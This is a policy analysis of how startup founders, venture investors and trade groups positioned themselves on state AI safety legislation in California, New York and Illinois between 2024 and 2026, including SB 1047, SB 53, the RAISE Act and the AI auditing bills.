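The signature counts, 140 for YC's side against the bill and 21 in support, are consistent with very different splits of opinion among the 4,200 startups. If the startups were evenly divided, 6.7% of the opponents signed and 1% of the supporters did. YC could easily have achieved the higher rate, since it had a list of founders, a full-time lobbyist and the attention an investor gets. If 87% of startups opposed the bill, just under 4% on each side signed something. The counts are also consistent with most founders never having read the bill.

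### When investors and founders want different things

A venture capital fund and a typical founder in its portfolio can have different interests in a law like SB 1047, because most startups fail or grow only modestly and a few very large successes produce most of a fund's profit. Suppose a fund owns shares in 100 AI companies, and one is worth as much as the other 99 together. If only that company trains a $100 million model, a safety law aimed at such models applies to 1% of the founders but half the fund's value.

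Ramaswamy mentioned that several of Andreessen Horowitz's companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. The firm had invested in OpenAI and xAI, both of which the bill would probably have covered. Opposing the bill made sense for those investments, whatever its effect on the firm's smaller companies. A founder who built a sales tool on OpenAI's models had much less to lose, and might have gained if the law prevented an accident.

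The difference between investors' and founders' interests is easy to exaggerate. Investors also want their small companies to have cheap models to build on, and founders often hope that their company will be the one that grows. Startups' interests are also mixed, according to Bloomberg, because they want the largest companies to be weak enough to compete with but rich enough to buy them. YC's long campaign against Google suggests that YC was not simply repeating Big Tech's position, even when they agreed on a bill.

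Dependence on investors could also have affected which founders spoke. Franklin told Newsom that venture capitalists work closely with their companies, "often taking board seats". A director can vote to replace a chief executive, and an investor can refuse to invest in the next round or warn other investors away. There is no public evidence that YC or a16z threatened anyone over SB 1047. Even without a threat, a founder could see that publicly contradicting an investor is risky and that signing the investor's letter is quick and may earn goodwill.

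Founders who supported the bill also risked disapproval from their peers. Bloomberg wrote that people in the technology world "widely reviled" the bill, and Tan had publicly mocked some of its supporters as effective altruists. A founder with moderate views could reasonably have kept quiet, which would make support look rarer than it was.

There was also pressure to support the bill, or at least not to oppose it. Several of the bill's supporters had links to donors who worried about AI risk, and a company with safety-minded researchers or customers might have wanted to be seen on their side. Founders who disliked the bill could have kept quiet to avoid looking careless about mass casualties. These effects were probably weaker in San Francisco in 2024 than the pressure to oppose the bill, but nobody has measured either kind of pressure.

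The organisers' reach matters even if no founder felt pressured. YC could contact thousands of founders directly, and a16z had a large podcast audience. The supporters' joint letter probably reached mainly people in AI safety. A founder outside both networks might have heard about the bill only after both lists of signatories had closed, and might have had no strong opinion on it.

KQED reported that Silicon Valley's lobbying groups kept most of their complaints about California's AI bills inside Sacramento and gave full or qualified support to some bills, such as one requiring labels on political ads made with AI. SB 1047 was the exception and prompted open letters, so founders heard far more about it than about other bills that might have affected their products sooner.

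### Founders who opposed the bill for their own reasons

Some founders opposed SB 1047 without any sign that an investor had asked them to. Simon Bain, the founder of OmniIndex in San Jose, told ITPro that he agreed with the objections in YC's letter, which his company had not signed. He wanted regulators to stop worrying about kill switches and deal with copyright infringement and the environmental damage caused by large language models. An investor in companies that train such models would be unlikely to suggest those complaints.

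Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentauros AI, told Goldman that he had read every version of the bill. He objected to an unelected board applying vague standards and warned that officials could move the threshold "up or down". He preferred laws on particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons or voice-cloning scams. He later signed the veto letter, so he was partly involved in the campaign, but his objections were specific and he had clearly followed the amendments.

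Founders had also begun to organise before YC's letter appeared. On 7 June, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that Silicon Valley AI entrepreneurs were increasing their efforts against the bill. The a16z podcast had come out only a day earlier, so it is unlikely to have started those efforts, though the firm may already have been speaking to founders privately.

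The personal messages on the veto letter are more informative than the signatures. Cole Roberts of Tulip Trials, which used AI in healthcare, wrote that his company could not do its work without open source AI. Yuriy Dybskiy of Puma.tech described open models as the only way for a "small and scrappy startup" like his to compete. Neither company was likely to be covered by the bill, but both founders worried that larger developers might stop publishing open models. Last had not really addressed this indirect effect in his letter for Notion. a16z and Engine do seem to have expressed a fear that founders like these already had.

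Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, which adapted open-weight models, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of SB 1047. If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, moving would not have exempted Nous, which was far below the bill's thresholds anyway. Quesnelle's opposition was real and apparently strong enough to act on, but it is unclear whether he was responding to the bill's text or to what others had told him about it.

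Founders who supported the bill rarely challenged the investors' right to speak for them. Last criticised some of the opponents' claims, but he argued from Notion's experience and did not accuse YC or a16z of misrepresenting startups. No YC founder seems to have publicly disowned the June letter. But at least one YC company, Depict.ai, supported the bill, and the Assembly still listed it as a supporter for the hearing on 18 June, three days before news of the letter broke.

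Musk's company xAI took investment from a16z in May 2024, while a16z was preparing its campaign against the bill. By the end of August, Musk had endorsed the bill. His endorsement shows that a16z did not speak for everyone in its portfolio. But few founders could oppose an investor so easily, and we can infer little from his example about how freely a founder with six months of cash could have disagreed.

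### The employees who disagreed with their companies

In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of large AI companies, acting in a personal capacity, signed the statement supporting SB 1047 that xAI's head of legal also signed. They included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which opposed the bill.

Some of their colleagues disagreed. Lukasz Kaiser, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the veto letter that month, as did a software engineer at Google and three people who listed Meta as their employer. OpenAI officially opposed the bill but had staff on both sides.

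Employees also had an interest in the bill that their employers did not share, because it would have protected people who reported dangerous models to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that year, told The Markup that these protections were among his reasons for supporting the bill. Meta, Microsoft and Google said very little about them in their long letters to legislators.

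The employees' statement has the same weakness as the founders' letters. Its signers were self-selected, and there were only a hundred of them at companies with tens of thousands of employees. It shows that some employees disagreed with their employers' opposition to SB 1047, but not that most AI researchers supported the bill.

Still, Google was entitled to state a company position whatever its engineers thought, while YC was claiming to speak for companies it did not run, whose founders had their own views of the risks. Its letter could fairly have claimed to represent the people who signed it, but legislators would have had to ask the other founders for their views.

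## The founders who endorsed SB 53 in 2025

In September 2025, the week after the California legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *What They Are Saying*, a collection of statements from eight people who welcomed the bill. Three of them, Steve Newman, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Darius Emrani, came from startups. The collection also includes statements from academics and people from advocacy and philanthropic groups. Wiener's staff had no reason to quote founders who disliked his bill, so the statements show that some founders supported SB 53, but not how common that support was.

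### Newman, Stuhlmüller and Emrani

Newman had worked in technology since 1984 and had co-founded eight startups, including Writely, the online word processor that became Google Docs. He called AI the most exciting technology he had seen, and he supported SB 53 because it would "make sure we have information about risks from this technology". Wiener's office listed Newman's past companies but no current one, so he had no obvious commercial stake in the bill. Self-interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for his support, but he was also not speaking as someone who expected to run a startup under the law.

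Stuhlmüller's company, Elicit, had already supported SB 1047. He said Elicit was built on the idea that AI can help people make better-informed decisions, and that the bill would help provide the evidence for "informed policy decisions about AI". Elicit is a customer of larger developers and might learn something about them from the required disclosures, but these cover catastrophic risks, not how often a model misreads a scientific paper.

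The public will get less evidence than Stuhlmüller's statement suggests. Large frontier developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They submit their assessments of models used internally to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will give legislators only an anonymised annual summary, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

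Emrani was an autonomous vehicle engineer before he ran Scorecard, a platform for companies that build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). He called self-driving cars "the first AI agents" and said transparency had made that industry safer. He wanted to use the same approach to speed up the safe deployment of other agents.

The comparison leaves out that California requires self-driving car companies to hold permits as well as report collisions. The state can suspend those permits, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. SB 53 requires reports but no permits. Car crashes also happen often enough for regulators to compare companies and see whether they are improving, whereas catastrophic AI incidents should be too rare for that.

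Emrani's company, Scorecard, could gain customers if the law made companies more interested in testing their AI systems, although SB 53 does not require the makers of agents to test anything. Scorecard joined the bill's supporters between mid-July and early August, just after legislators had added a requirement for yearly outside audits of large developers, starting in 2030. In early September, legislators removed that requirement, along with whistleblower protection for contractors such as outside testers. Emrani still praised the bill after that, so he can't have been relying on it to create an audit market.

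### A letter that the sponsors wrote

Stuhlmüller and Emrani had signed a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 7 August that made a much fuller argument. Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, published the letter with 34 signatures. Most of the text was nearly identical to passages from a letter by Secure AI Project, another sponsor, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted in its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The signatures therefore show that the founders agreed with the sponsors' case, but they reveal little about which parts mattered to them.

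Five other people signed for small firms: Oliver Edholm of Depict.ai, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, Nick Fitz of Momentum, Connor Flexman of EarningsStream and Jacob Eliosoff of Trevi Digital Assets Fund. Eon was new to the list, but Andregg had earlier co-founded Fathom Radiant, which supported SB 1047. Judging by their names, EarningsStream and Trevi worked in finance. As in 2024, the small firms included both AI startups and other businesses.

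The signatories wrote that SB 53 "would impose no burden on smaller companies". This was accurate in August but slightly less so in September, when legislators added the lighter duties for smaller frontier developers. The change hardly mattered in practice, since the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models that met the final thresholds, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

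None of the seven firms appears to have been close to training such a model. Like most of SB 1047's early supporters, they were recommending duties for other companies. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in September, was the only supporter that clearly expected to be subject to all of its duties.

### What changed in the case to startups

In 2024 opponents had warned that fear of liability would stop large developers from publishing the models that startups built on. SB 53 gave developers much less reason for that fear, because it doesn't ban the release of risky models or impose a general duty to take reasonable care. Wiener's office stressed that it adds no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. A developer can still face a penalty for breaking the disclosure rules or its own published framework, but it can comply with both without withholding a model.

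Liability had been a large part of the 2024 campaign against SB 1047. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) reported an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which predicted that the bill would create substantial uncertainty about liability for AI startups and that large parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. That forecast would have been hard to make about SB 53, which mainly requires companies to report information.

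Legislators also addressed the fear that officials would later extend the rules to startups. The July 2025 version of the bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to ask the legislature for a new law. In September legislators removed the power to redefine the term. California's Department of Technology now recommends changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Some founders had worried in 2024 that an unelected board would move the threshold, and these changes gave them much less to object to.

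These changes made SB 53 easier for startups to accept, but they also left startups with less protection from a disaster at a supplier than SB 1047 would have given them. Simon Last argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would benefit Notion by making its suppliers take precautions. SB 53 requires large developers to explain their precautions and keep to them, so a developer with a weak plan can comply by publishing and following it. Publicity might shame that developer into doing better.

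That probably explains why the three founders spoke about information and evidence rather than preventing accidents. Their claims were more modest than Last's and easier to defend, since a company can hardly lose much when someone else publishes a safety plan. For the same reason, we learn less from their support than we would have from support for SB 1047 about whether founders would accept strict rules on the models they depend on.

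### CalCompute as an offer to startups

SB 53 kept CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, which supporters presented as help for startups. The August letter said it would make computing more accessible and support "in particular, smaller startups". A small company could save a lot. At the 2024 price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, using 100 H100 chips for a month costs $144,000 to $216,000, roughly a year's pay for one engineer.

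SB 53 did not build or fund a cluster, however. If the legislature appropriates money, a consortium will design one and submit its plan by 1 January 2027, but the cluster itself will still need funding. The sponsors reassured the Appropriations Committee that the CalCompute provisions would add no state costs without an appropriation. Because that money was not guaranteed, founders could not count on getting any computing from CalCompute.

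Startups would also have to compete with universities for time on CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) justified the cluster mainly by academics' lack of computing, quoting a Washington Post report that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 GPUs while Meta was aiming for 350,000. The consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California. The consortium's 14 members are four people from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from public interest groups and four technical experts. A founder could serve as one of the technical experts, but the law reserves no places for startups.

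There is little sign that founders supported SB 53 because of CalCompute. In April 2025, the bill consisted only of CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and only one of its 13 supporters besides the sponsors, EarningsStream, was clearly a company. Five more small firms had joined by mid-July, after Wiener added the disclosure requirements. The sponsors may have contacted more people by then, but a founder who mainly wanted cheap computing had as much reason to support the bill in April as in July.

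### The two coalitions compared

The committee lists for the two California bills look quite different. The table below does not count sponsors as supporters, and its September 2025 figure for small companies and funds excludes Anthropic.

| | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, April 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 38 | 36 | 13 | 35 | 51 |
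| Small companies and funds among them | 21 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Opponents, including those asking for amendments | 9 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Startups and venture capital firms among the opponents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small companies and funds made up more than half of SB 1047's supporters in April 2024, but about 14% of SB 53's in September 2025. Depict.ai, Elicit and Momentum supported both bills. SB 53's list of supporters does not include the other 15 companies on the first SB 1047 list, such as AE Studio, Gladstone AI, Imbue and Lovable, or the three investors on that list. It also does not include Notion, Magic or xAI, which backed SB 1047 later.

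SB 53 was a much milder bill, but it attracted fewer small companies. The missing founders had not necessarily turned against regulation. Some companies may be absent because nobody asked them to sign again, and founders had less reason to speak up for a bill that was less fiercely contested. We can't tell from the lists which explanation is right, though Andregg's move from Fathom Radiant to Eon shows that the company names could change even when the people behind them didn't.

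The sponsors also found other allies. On 24 September, Encode (2025) and 22 other organisations, mostly child-safety and civil-society groups, wrote to Newsom asking him to sign. They argued that lawmakers had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI. No startup signed the letter. In 2024, by contrast, opponents had argued mainly about what would happen to startups, and Wiener needed founders to answer them.

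It is harder to tell from the lists whether startup opposition shrank, because they never included any. In 2024 they omitted the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter. They also omitted Andreessen Horowitz, which Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* named among SB 1047's opponents.

Still, the timing makes the 2025 list somewhat more informative. The June 2024 list came out days before Y Combinator's letter, while the committee analysed SB 53 on 11 September 2025, when the bill was almost through the legislature. The committee mentioned only business and trade groups in its account of the opposition. If founders had campaigned on the scale of 2024, there would probably have been some record of it by then. Organised startup opposition was most likely weaker in 2025, though individual founders may have disliked SB 53 without writing to anyone.

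The trade groups' opposition softened between SB 1047 and SB 53. CalChamber (2024) and its allies had opposed SB 1047 outright before its first hearing. On SB 53, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked for amendments and acknowledged "meaningful improvements" to the bill. The committee warned that groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so some of the nine opponents may have softened further.

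### What opponents said about startups in 2025

Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 outright, said in July that the bill's safety protocols would create "a heavy administrative burden" for startups and smaller companies. This complaint didn't apply to startups in general, because the computing threshold already excluded all but a few heavily funded ones. The revenue threshold then addressed most of the remaining concern about those few.

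The group also relied partly on an old draft, as the venture capital association had in 2024. It criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which legislators had already replaced with the 10^26 FLOP test.

CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet made nearly the opposite complaint. They said SB 53 was wrong to focus on large developers because small companies could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had some support from the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, which had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size and used the same example.

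Yet DeepSeek is a poor argument against the revenue threshold. The company reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. By the formula used earlier for Imbue, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of California's computing threshold. SB 53 would not have covered the model even without a revenue test. Covering it would have required a much lower computing threshold or a test of what models can do, and either change could have brought in startups that SB 53 does not cover. The three groups also wrote as if companies with revenue below $500 million had no duties, although the September text gave smaller frontier developers the lighter duties.

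It is odd that groups that had warned about the effect on startups in 2024 asked for wider coverage a year later. In July 2025 they did say that the state should avoid "stifling innovation in lower-resourced environments", and a test based on risk could in theory exempt harmless models from companies of any size. But TechNet's members included large AI companies, and Transformer had reported in 2024 that leading developers were lobbying through groups like it. An exemption for smaller rivals appeals less to those companies than to a startup.

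The three groups had a better point about downstream developers. They wanted the law to say that a frontier developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. Otherwise, they argued, accountability would become confused and innovation would suffer. This was a milder form of the 2024 warning about open-weight models. Legislators partly addressed it by limiting most reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm and by excluding harm that the frontier model did not materially contribute to. They did not write the clear exemption the groups wanted, but a reporting duty gives a developer much less reason to withhold a model than SB 1047's ban on risky releases would have.

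According to the United States Studies Centre, Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws might violate the US Constitution by placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce. The firm had raised the same objection in 2024. OpenAI and Meta gave SB 53 soft support but warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back American innovation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so its position had changed more than Andreessen Horowitz's.

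A patchwork of state laws is a real problem for a company that trains frontier models and has to report to several states on different deadlines. SB 53 reduces the problem slightly by stopping California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. For most startups, the patchwork argument is a weak objection to SB 53. If all 50 states copied its thresholds, a company far below 10^26 FLOP would have no frontier developer duties in any of them. It would have more to worry about if states chose lower thresholds or regulated the products that startups sell, because even a company with nothing to report would need to find out which laws applied to it.

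## New York, Illinois and the state bills of 2026

Founders publicly endorsed both of California's frontier bills, but they are hard to find among the backers of New York's RAISE Act. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter rules on large technology companies, credited parents and advocacy organisations. It cited a letter from more than 150 New York parents and a coalition letter that compared AI with social media, but named no founder or AI company among the supporters. One group's press release isn't a complete record, and some founders may have written to legislators privately. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, had worked at the software company Palantir before entering politics, but he wasn't speaking for a startup.

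The bill's opponents, by contrast, often talked about startups. The main opponents were a new lobbying group, a set of New York investors and the trade group Tech:NYC.

### The opposition in startups' name

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had led the startup campaign against SB 1047, launched the American Innovators Network on 2 April 2025 with three companies, Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Axios (2025) reported that the network would register to lobby and that Vanessa Day, a vice president at the political consultancy Targeted Victory, would run it. The network described itself as "solely committed to representing America's Little Tech ecosystem".

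Three companies were weak evidence for that claim. Anyscale sells software for running AI programs across many computers, Sourcegraph makes tools for programmers, and Exowatt makes energy equipment for data centres. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in all three. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, joined later, and Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 for about $14 billion. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) had defined Little Tech as startups "as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents". That definition sets no limit on size, but it is an awkward fit for a company nearly half owned by Meta.

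By April 2026 the American Innovators Network (2026) had 31 partners. Excluding Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and its accelerator, Speedrun, 28 were companies, compared with at most 21 that had backed SB 1047. The network's partners include the drone maker Skydio, Applied Intuition, and Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot. Marc Andreessen sits on the boards of both Applied Intuition and Meta, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group critical of corporate influence. The partner list doesn't show who funds the network or whether the companies approve its position on each bill.

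In June 2025, City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reported that the network planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork in New York. Literally, that means at least $1 million, though people often use the phrase loosely.

The network's memo to legislators opposed RAISE along with other bills, including the New York Artificial Intelligence Act, which had its own reporting requirements, and a bill on disclosing the data used to train generative AI. A small company might well have had duties under one of those bills, but RAISE applied only to developers of very expensive models. The memo also warned that teachers and domestic violence services could get into legal trouble for using AI. That could not have happened under RAISE, which placed no duties on people who only used a model. A founder who read the memo quickly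 could have blamed RAISE for the risks of the other bills.

Founders could not have learned from the sponsors' replies in the same article whether the bill applied to their companies. Bores criticised Andreessen Horowitz for hiring Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted over a death on the New York subway. Senator Andrew Gounardes said that the biggest voices in tech had bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign.

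The investors wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 29 May. Their letter, published by Empire Report as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), has 31 signatures, ten of them from Union Square Ventures. The signatories spoke as investors and did not claim to represent founders. They feared that a shortage of qualified auditors would delay new models and favour large corporations over startups, and that the bill's liability rules would stop small teams from releasing open-source models.

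The investors did not mention the bill's spending threshold. By their own figures, New York City had more than 2,000 AI startups, and its AI companies had raised over $27 billion since 2019. That is an average of roughly $13.5 million each to cover all expenses, while the bill applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing alone. An audit bottleneck would have delayed those large developers first. It could have hurt startups waiting to build on the delayed models, but it would hardly have given the large developers an advantage.

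Tech:NYC (2025) made a similar complaint on 18 June, after the legislature passed the bill. Its president, Julie Samuels, who previously ran the startup advocacy group Engine, said that RAISE and several other bills would impose heavy burdens "especially [on] startups and smaller companies", but she didn't say which bill would impose which burden.

Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund Leading the Future, the political fund that campaigned against Bores. But Fortune (2025) described the fund's aim as supporting AI-friendly politicians rather than representing startups.

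### Would every startup eventually have been covered?

The American Innovators Network made its boldest claim on *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, a campaign page asking Hochul for a veto. The network argued that the $100 million threshold counted training costs "over the entire life of a company", including research, and that "every startup will eventually be covered".

The network was right that the total had no time limit. But the June 2025 bill covered only companies that had also trained a frontier model, normally a single model that cost more than $100 million in computing. A startup that spent $2 million a year training small models would pass $100 million after 50 years, and the bill still wouldn't have covered it. Startups that only pay for access to other companies' models have no training costs to count toward the total.

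The lifetime total made almost no difference for ordinary frontier models, because anyone who had trained one had already spent over $100 million on it. It mattered for distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The network warned about this rule, and the AI Alliance wrote that developers who spent more than $5 million on such a model would have obligations under the act. Neither explained that the developer would also need to have spent $100 million in total.

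The claim is closest to true for a well-funded company that trains many models. If the total included spending on all its models, a company spending $30 million a year would have passed $100 million in its fourth year, and one distilled model costing $6 million would then have brought it under the bill. If the total included only spending on frontier models, the bill would not have covered even that company.

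The table applies both versions of the act to five imaginary companies, all with revenue below $500 million a year.

| Company's training | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small models at $2 million a year for 50 years | Not covered | Not covered |
| One distilled model at $6 million, nothing else | Not covered | Not covered |
| $30 million a year for four years, including the distilled model | Covered on the broadest reading | Not covered if no model took 10^26 FLOP |
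| One model above 10^26 FLOP at $60 million | Not covered | Lighter duties |
| One model above 10^26 FLOP at $150 million | Covered | Lighter duties |

Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have cost more than $60 million at 2024 prices, but the cost could fall to that level as computing gets cheaper. The June bill's cost test would have exempted the developer of such a model at that price. Hochul's changes removed the test, so the amended law requires that developer to report safety incidents. The version that startup groups preferred therefore covers a few small developers that the original would not have covered, though its duties for them are much lighter.

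### How the opponents responded to the signed law

The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, released after the signing, was far friendlier than the veto campaign. Day said the network "ultimately" shared the act's intent, and she thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised "the unique needs of Little Tech". She still worried that the act would add to a patchwork of state rules for small developers.

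Tech:NYC (2025) drew the opposite conclusion about the patchwork, with Samuels calling the alignment with California's law "a positive step" towards reducing it. Tech:NYC had the better argument here, since a company can comply with two laws more easily when they use the same definitions.

Most startups had no duties under either version, so the amendments can't have directly relieved them of much. The indirect effect may have mattered more, because the final law dropped the June bill's ban on releasing risky models, the kind of rule that had worried users of open models in 2024. Politeness may also explain some of the change, because both groups would need to lobby Hochul again. She had scaled the bill back after lobbying from the tech industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025).

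### Who would carry out the audits in Illinois?

Small AI companies are just as hard to find in the public debate over Illinois's SB 315. Anyone can register a position with the Illinois legislature by filling in a short online form, so founders may have supported or opposed the bill without writing a letter. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it.

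The annual audits were the most disputed part. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped a similar requirement from RAISE after months of negotiations. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told an Illinois House committee that the audits were "an impossible compliance obligation" because the auditing profession was not ready to do them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to hire the auditors, evidently thought they could comply.

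NetChoice's complaint was about large developers, the only companies that need an audit. A shortage of auditors would benefit a startup that sells AI testing, because it could charge more and the law would guarantee buyers. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year, the market would be worth $20 million, which is very little to a global accounting firm but enough to support several companies of 20 or 30 people.

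But those companies may not get the work. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill. He said people broadly expected AI companies could use the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

The content of the audits also suits accountants. An auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce them. The work must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. A startup like Gray Swan sells a different service, attacking models to find their weaknesses. An accounting firm might hire it to check a technical claim, but the law doesn't require that.

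The developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Startups that build on the model could read the summary and might learn whether the developer follows its own safety plan, though they would learn less about whether the plan is any good.

### California's rules for auditors

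California's two auditing bills of 2025 and 2026 drew support from small companies with a commercial interest in them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to assess the risks of AI systems whose developers volunteer. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor, so both would help the auditing business mainly by making auditors more credible.

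BABL AI has audited AI systems since 2018. *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) reports that its founder, Shea Brown, testified at AB 1405's first committee hearing in spring 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named BABL AI, Holistic AI and Rocket-Hire as examples of existing auditors. The committee attributed much of the industry to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software, and said AB 1405 "legitimizes the growing market" for the auditors' services.

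That partly answers NetChoice's claim that nobody could do the audits Illinois wanted, because AI auditors existed and one law had already helped to create a market for them. But checking hiring software for bias is very different from checking whether a developer has followed its plan for preventing a biological attack.

BABL AI clearly had an interest in AB 1405, though the bill would also require it and other auditors to pay a registration fee, disclose how they work and avoid conflicts of interest. An established firm can meet those requirements more easily than a new one, and it benefits if the rules drive out careless competitors.

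The final law helps small auditors less than the committee's remark suggests. From 2029 anyone selling a covered AI audit must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), but licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the disclosure and independence rules. BABL AI would therefore gain an advantage over unregistered rivals, but not over the accounting firms that may also win the Illinois work.

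The sharpest conflict of interest concerned Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Under the April 2025 version of the bill, the Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have protected developers and users from nearly all claims for injury or property damage. Fathom told the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that only a handful of organisations, itself included, were likely to qualify as certifiers. The committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. At its request, the bill's author weakened the protection to a legal presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

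Fathom's *Open Letter* from scholars in support of the bill says the nonprofit takes money only from philanthropists, not from corporations. That makes personal profit a less likely motive than it would be for a startup, but a nonprofit can also want influence, and certification fees would have given it income. The bill's author later removed the liability protection.

The ten organisations listed as supporting SB 813 by July 2026 included two small companies, Eticas, which audits algorithms, and Meridian Governance Inc. The opponents were trade associations, including BSA, which represents software companies. In a warning about weak verifiers, BSA said that a state designation "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". That credibility also explains why an auditing company might want the designation even though the scheme is voluntary.

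The July version would also have created a state commission to set the standards, with one seat reserved for a business with fewer than 100 workers. The law that passed in September has no commission, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A state agency will consult working groups instead, so small AI companies can take part but have no reserved seat.

The committee lists for the two bills include no startup that would have to buy an audit, either as a supporter or as an opponent. But the lists are incomplete, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) did not include BABL AI among AB 1405's supporters in July 2025, three months after Brown's testimony.

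The trade associations' position was somewhat inconsistent. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two others complained that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards, yet they opposed AB 1405, which would have started to set the standards they said were missing. They had specific objections, including that the bill's whistleblower protections duplicated existing law. On SB 813, the Chamber reasonably doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to judge AI in medicine, finance and every other field.

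### One national standard or fifty sets of rules

The argument about differing state rules intensified as more states passed laws. In May 2025 the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank, published a letter in which several associations warned that RAISE would make New York "a de facto national regulator". TechNet told California legislators in 2026 that SB 813 would add to a patchwork that already included proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The usual remedy is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

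The American Innovators Network asked for a temporary pause on state AI rules in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* and promised to mobilise advocates in all 50 states. Its six listed partners were Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and four companies. Joining a lobbying group is weaker evidence of a founder's view than signing a letter about preemption, because a company may have joined for other reasons. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI rules from a budget bill.

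American Innovators Network's *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress* calls for a national policy that regulates the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models, so the network nominally accepts federal rules for developers. But if Congress paused state laws before passing its own, developers would have no legal duties specific to catastrophic risk until Congress acted. A founder could therefore want a single national standard and still oppose such a pause.

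A national standard could also be stricter than the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly privacy committee's July analysis, the draft would make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. A founder who prefers that draft to 50 state laws is asking for more oversight of frontier developers.

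Several founders discussed state rules at an Axios roundtable in New York on 3 June 2026. The American Innovators Network sponsored the event, and at least one speaker's company, Creed, was a partner in the network. Josh Schwartz, the chief executive of Phaselaw, said it was "nearly impossible" for an organisation to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. John Dearie, who runs the Center for American Entrepreneurship, called differing standards across 50 states confusing and dangerous.

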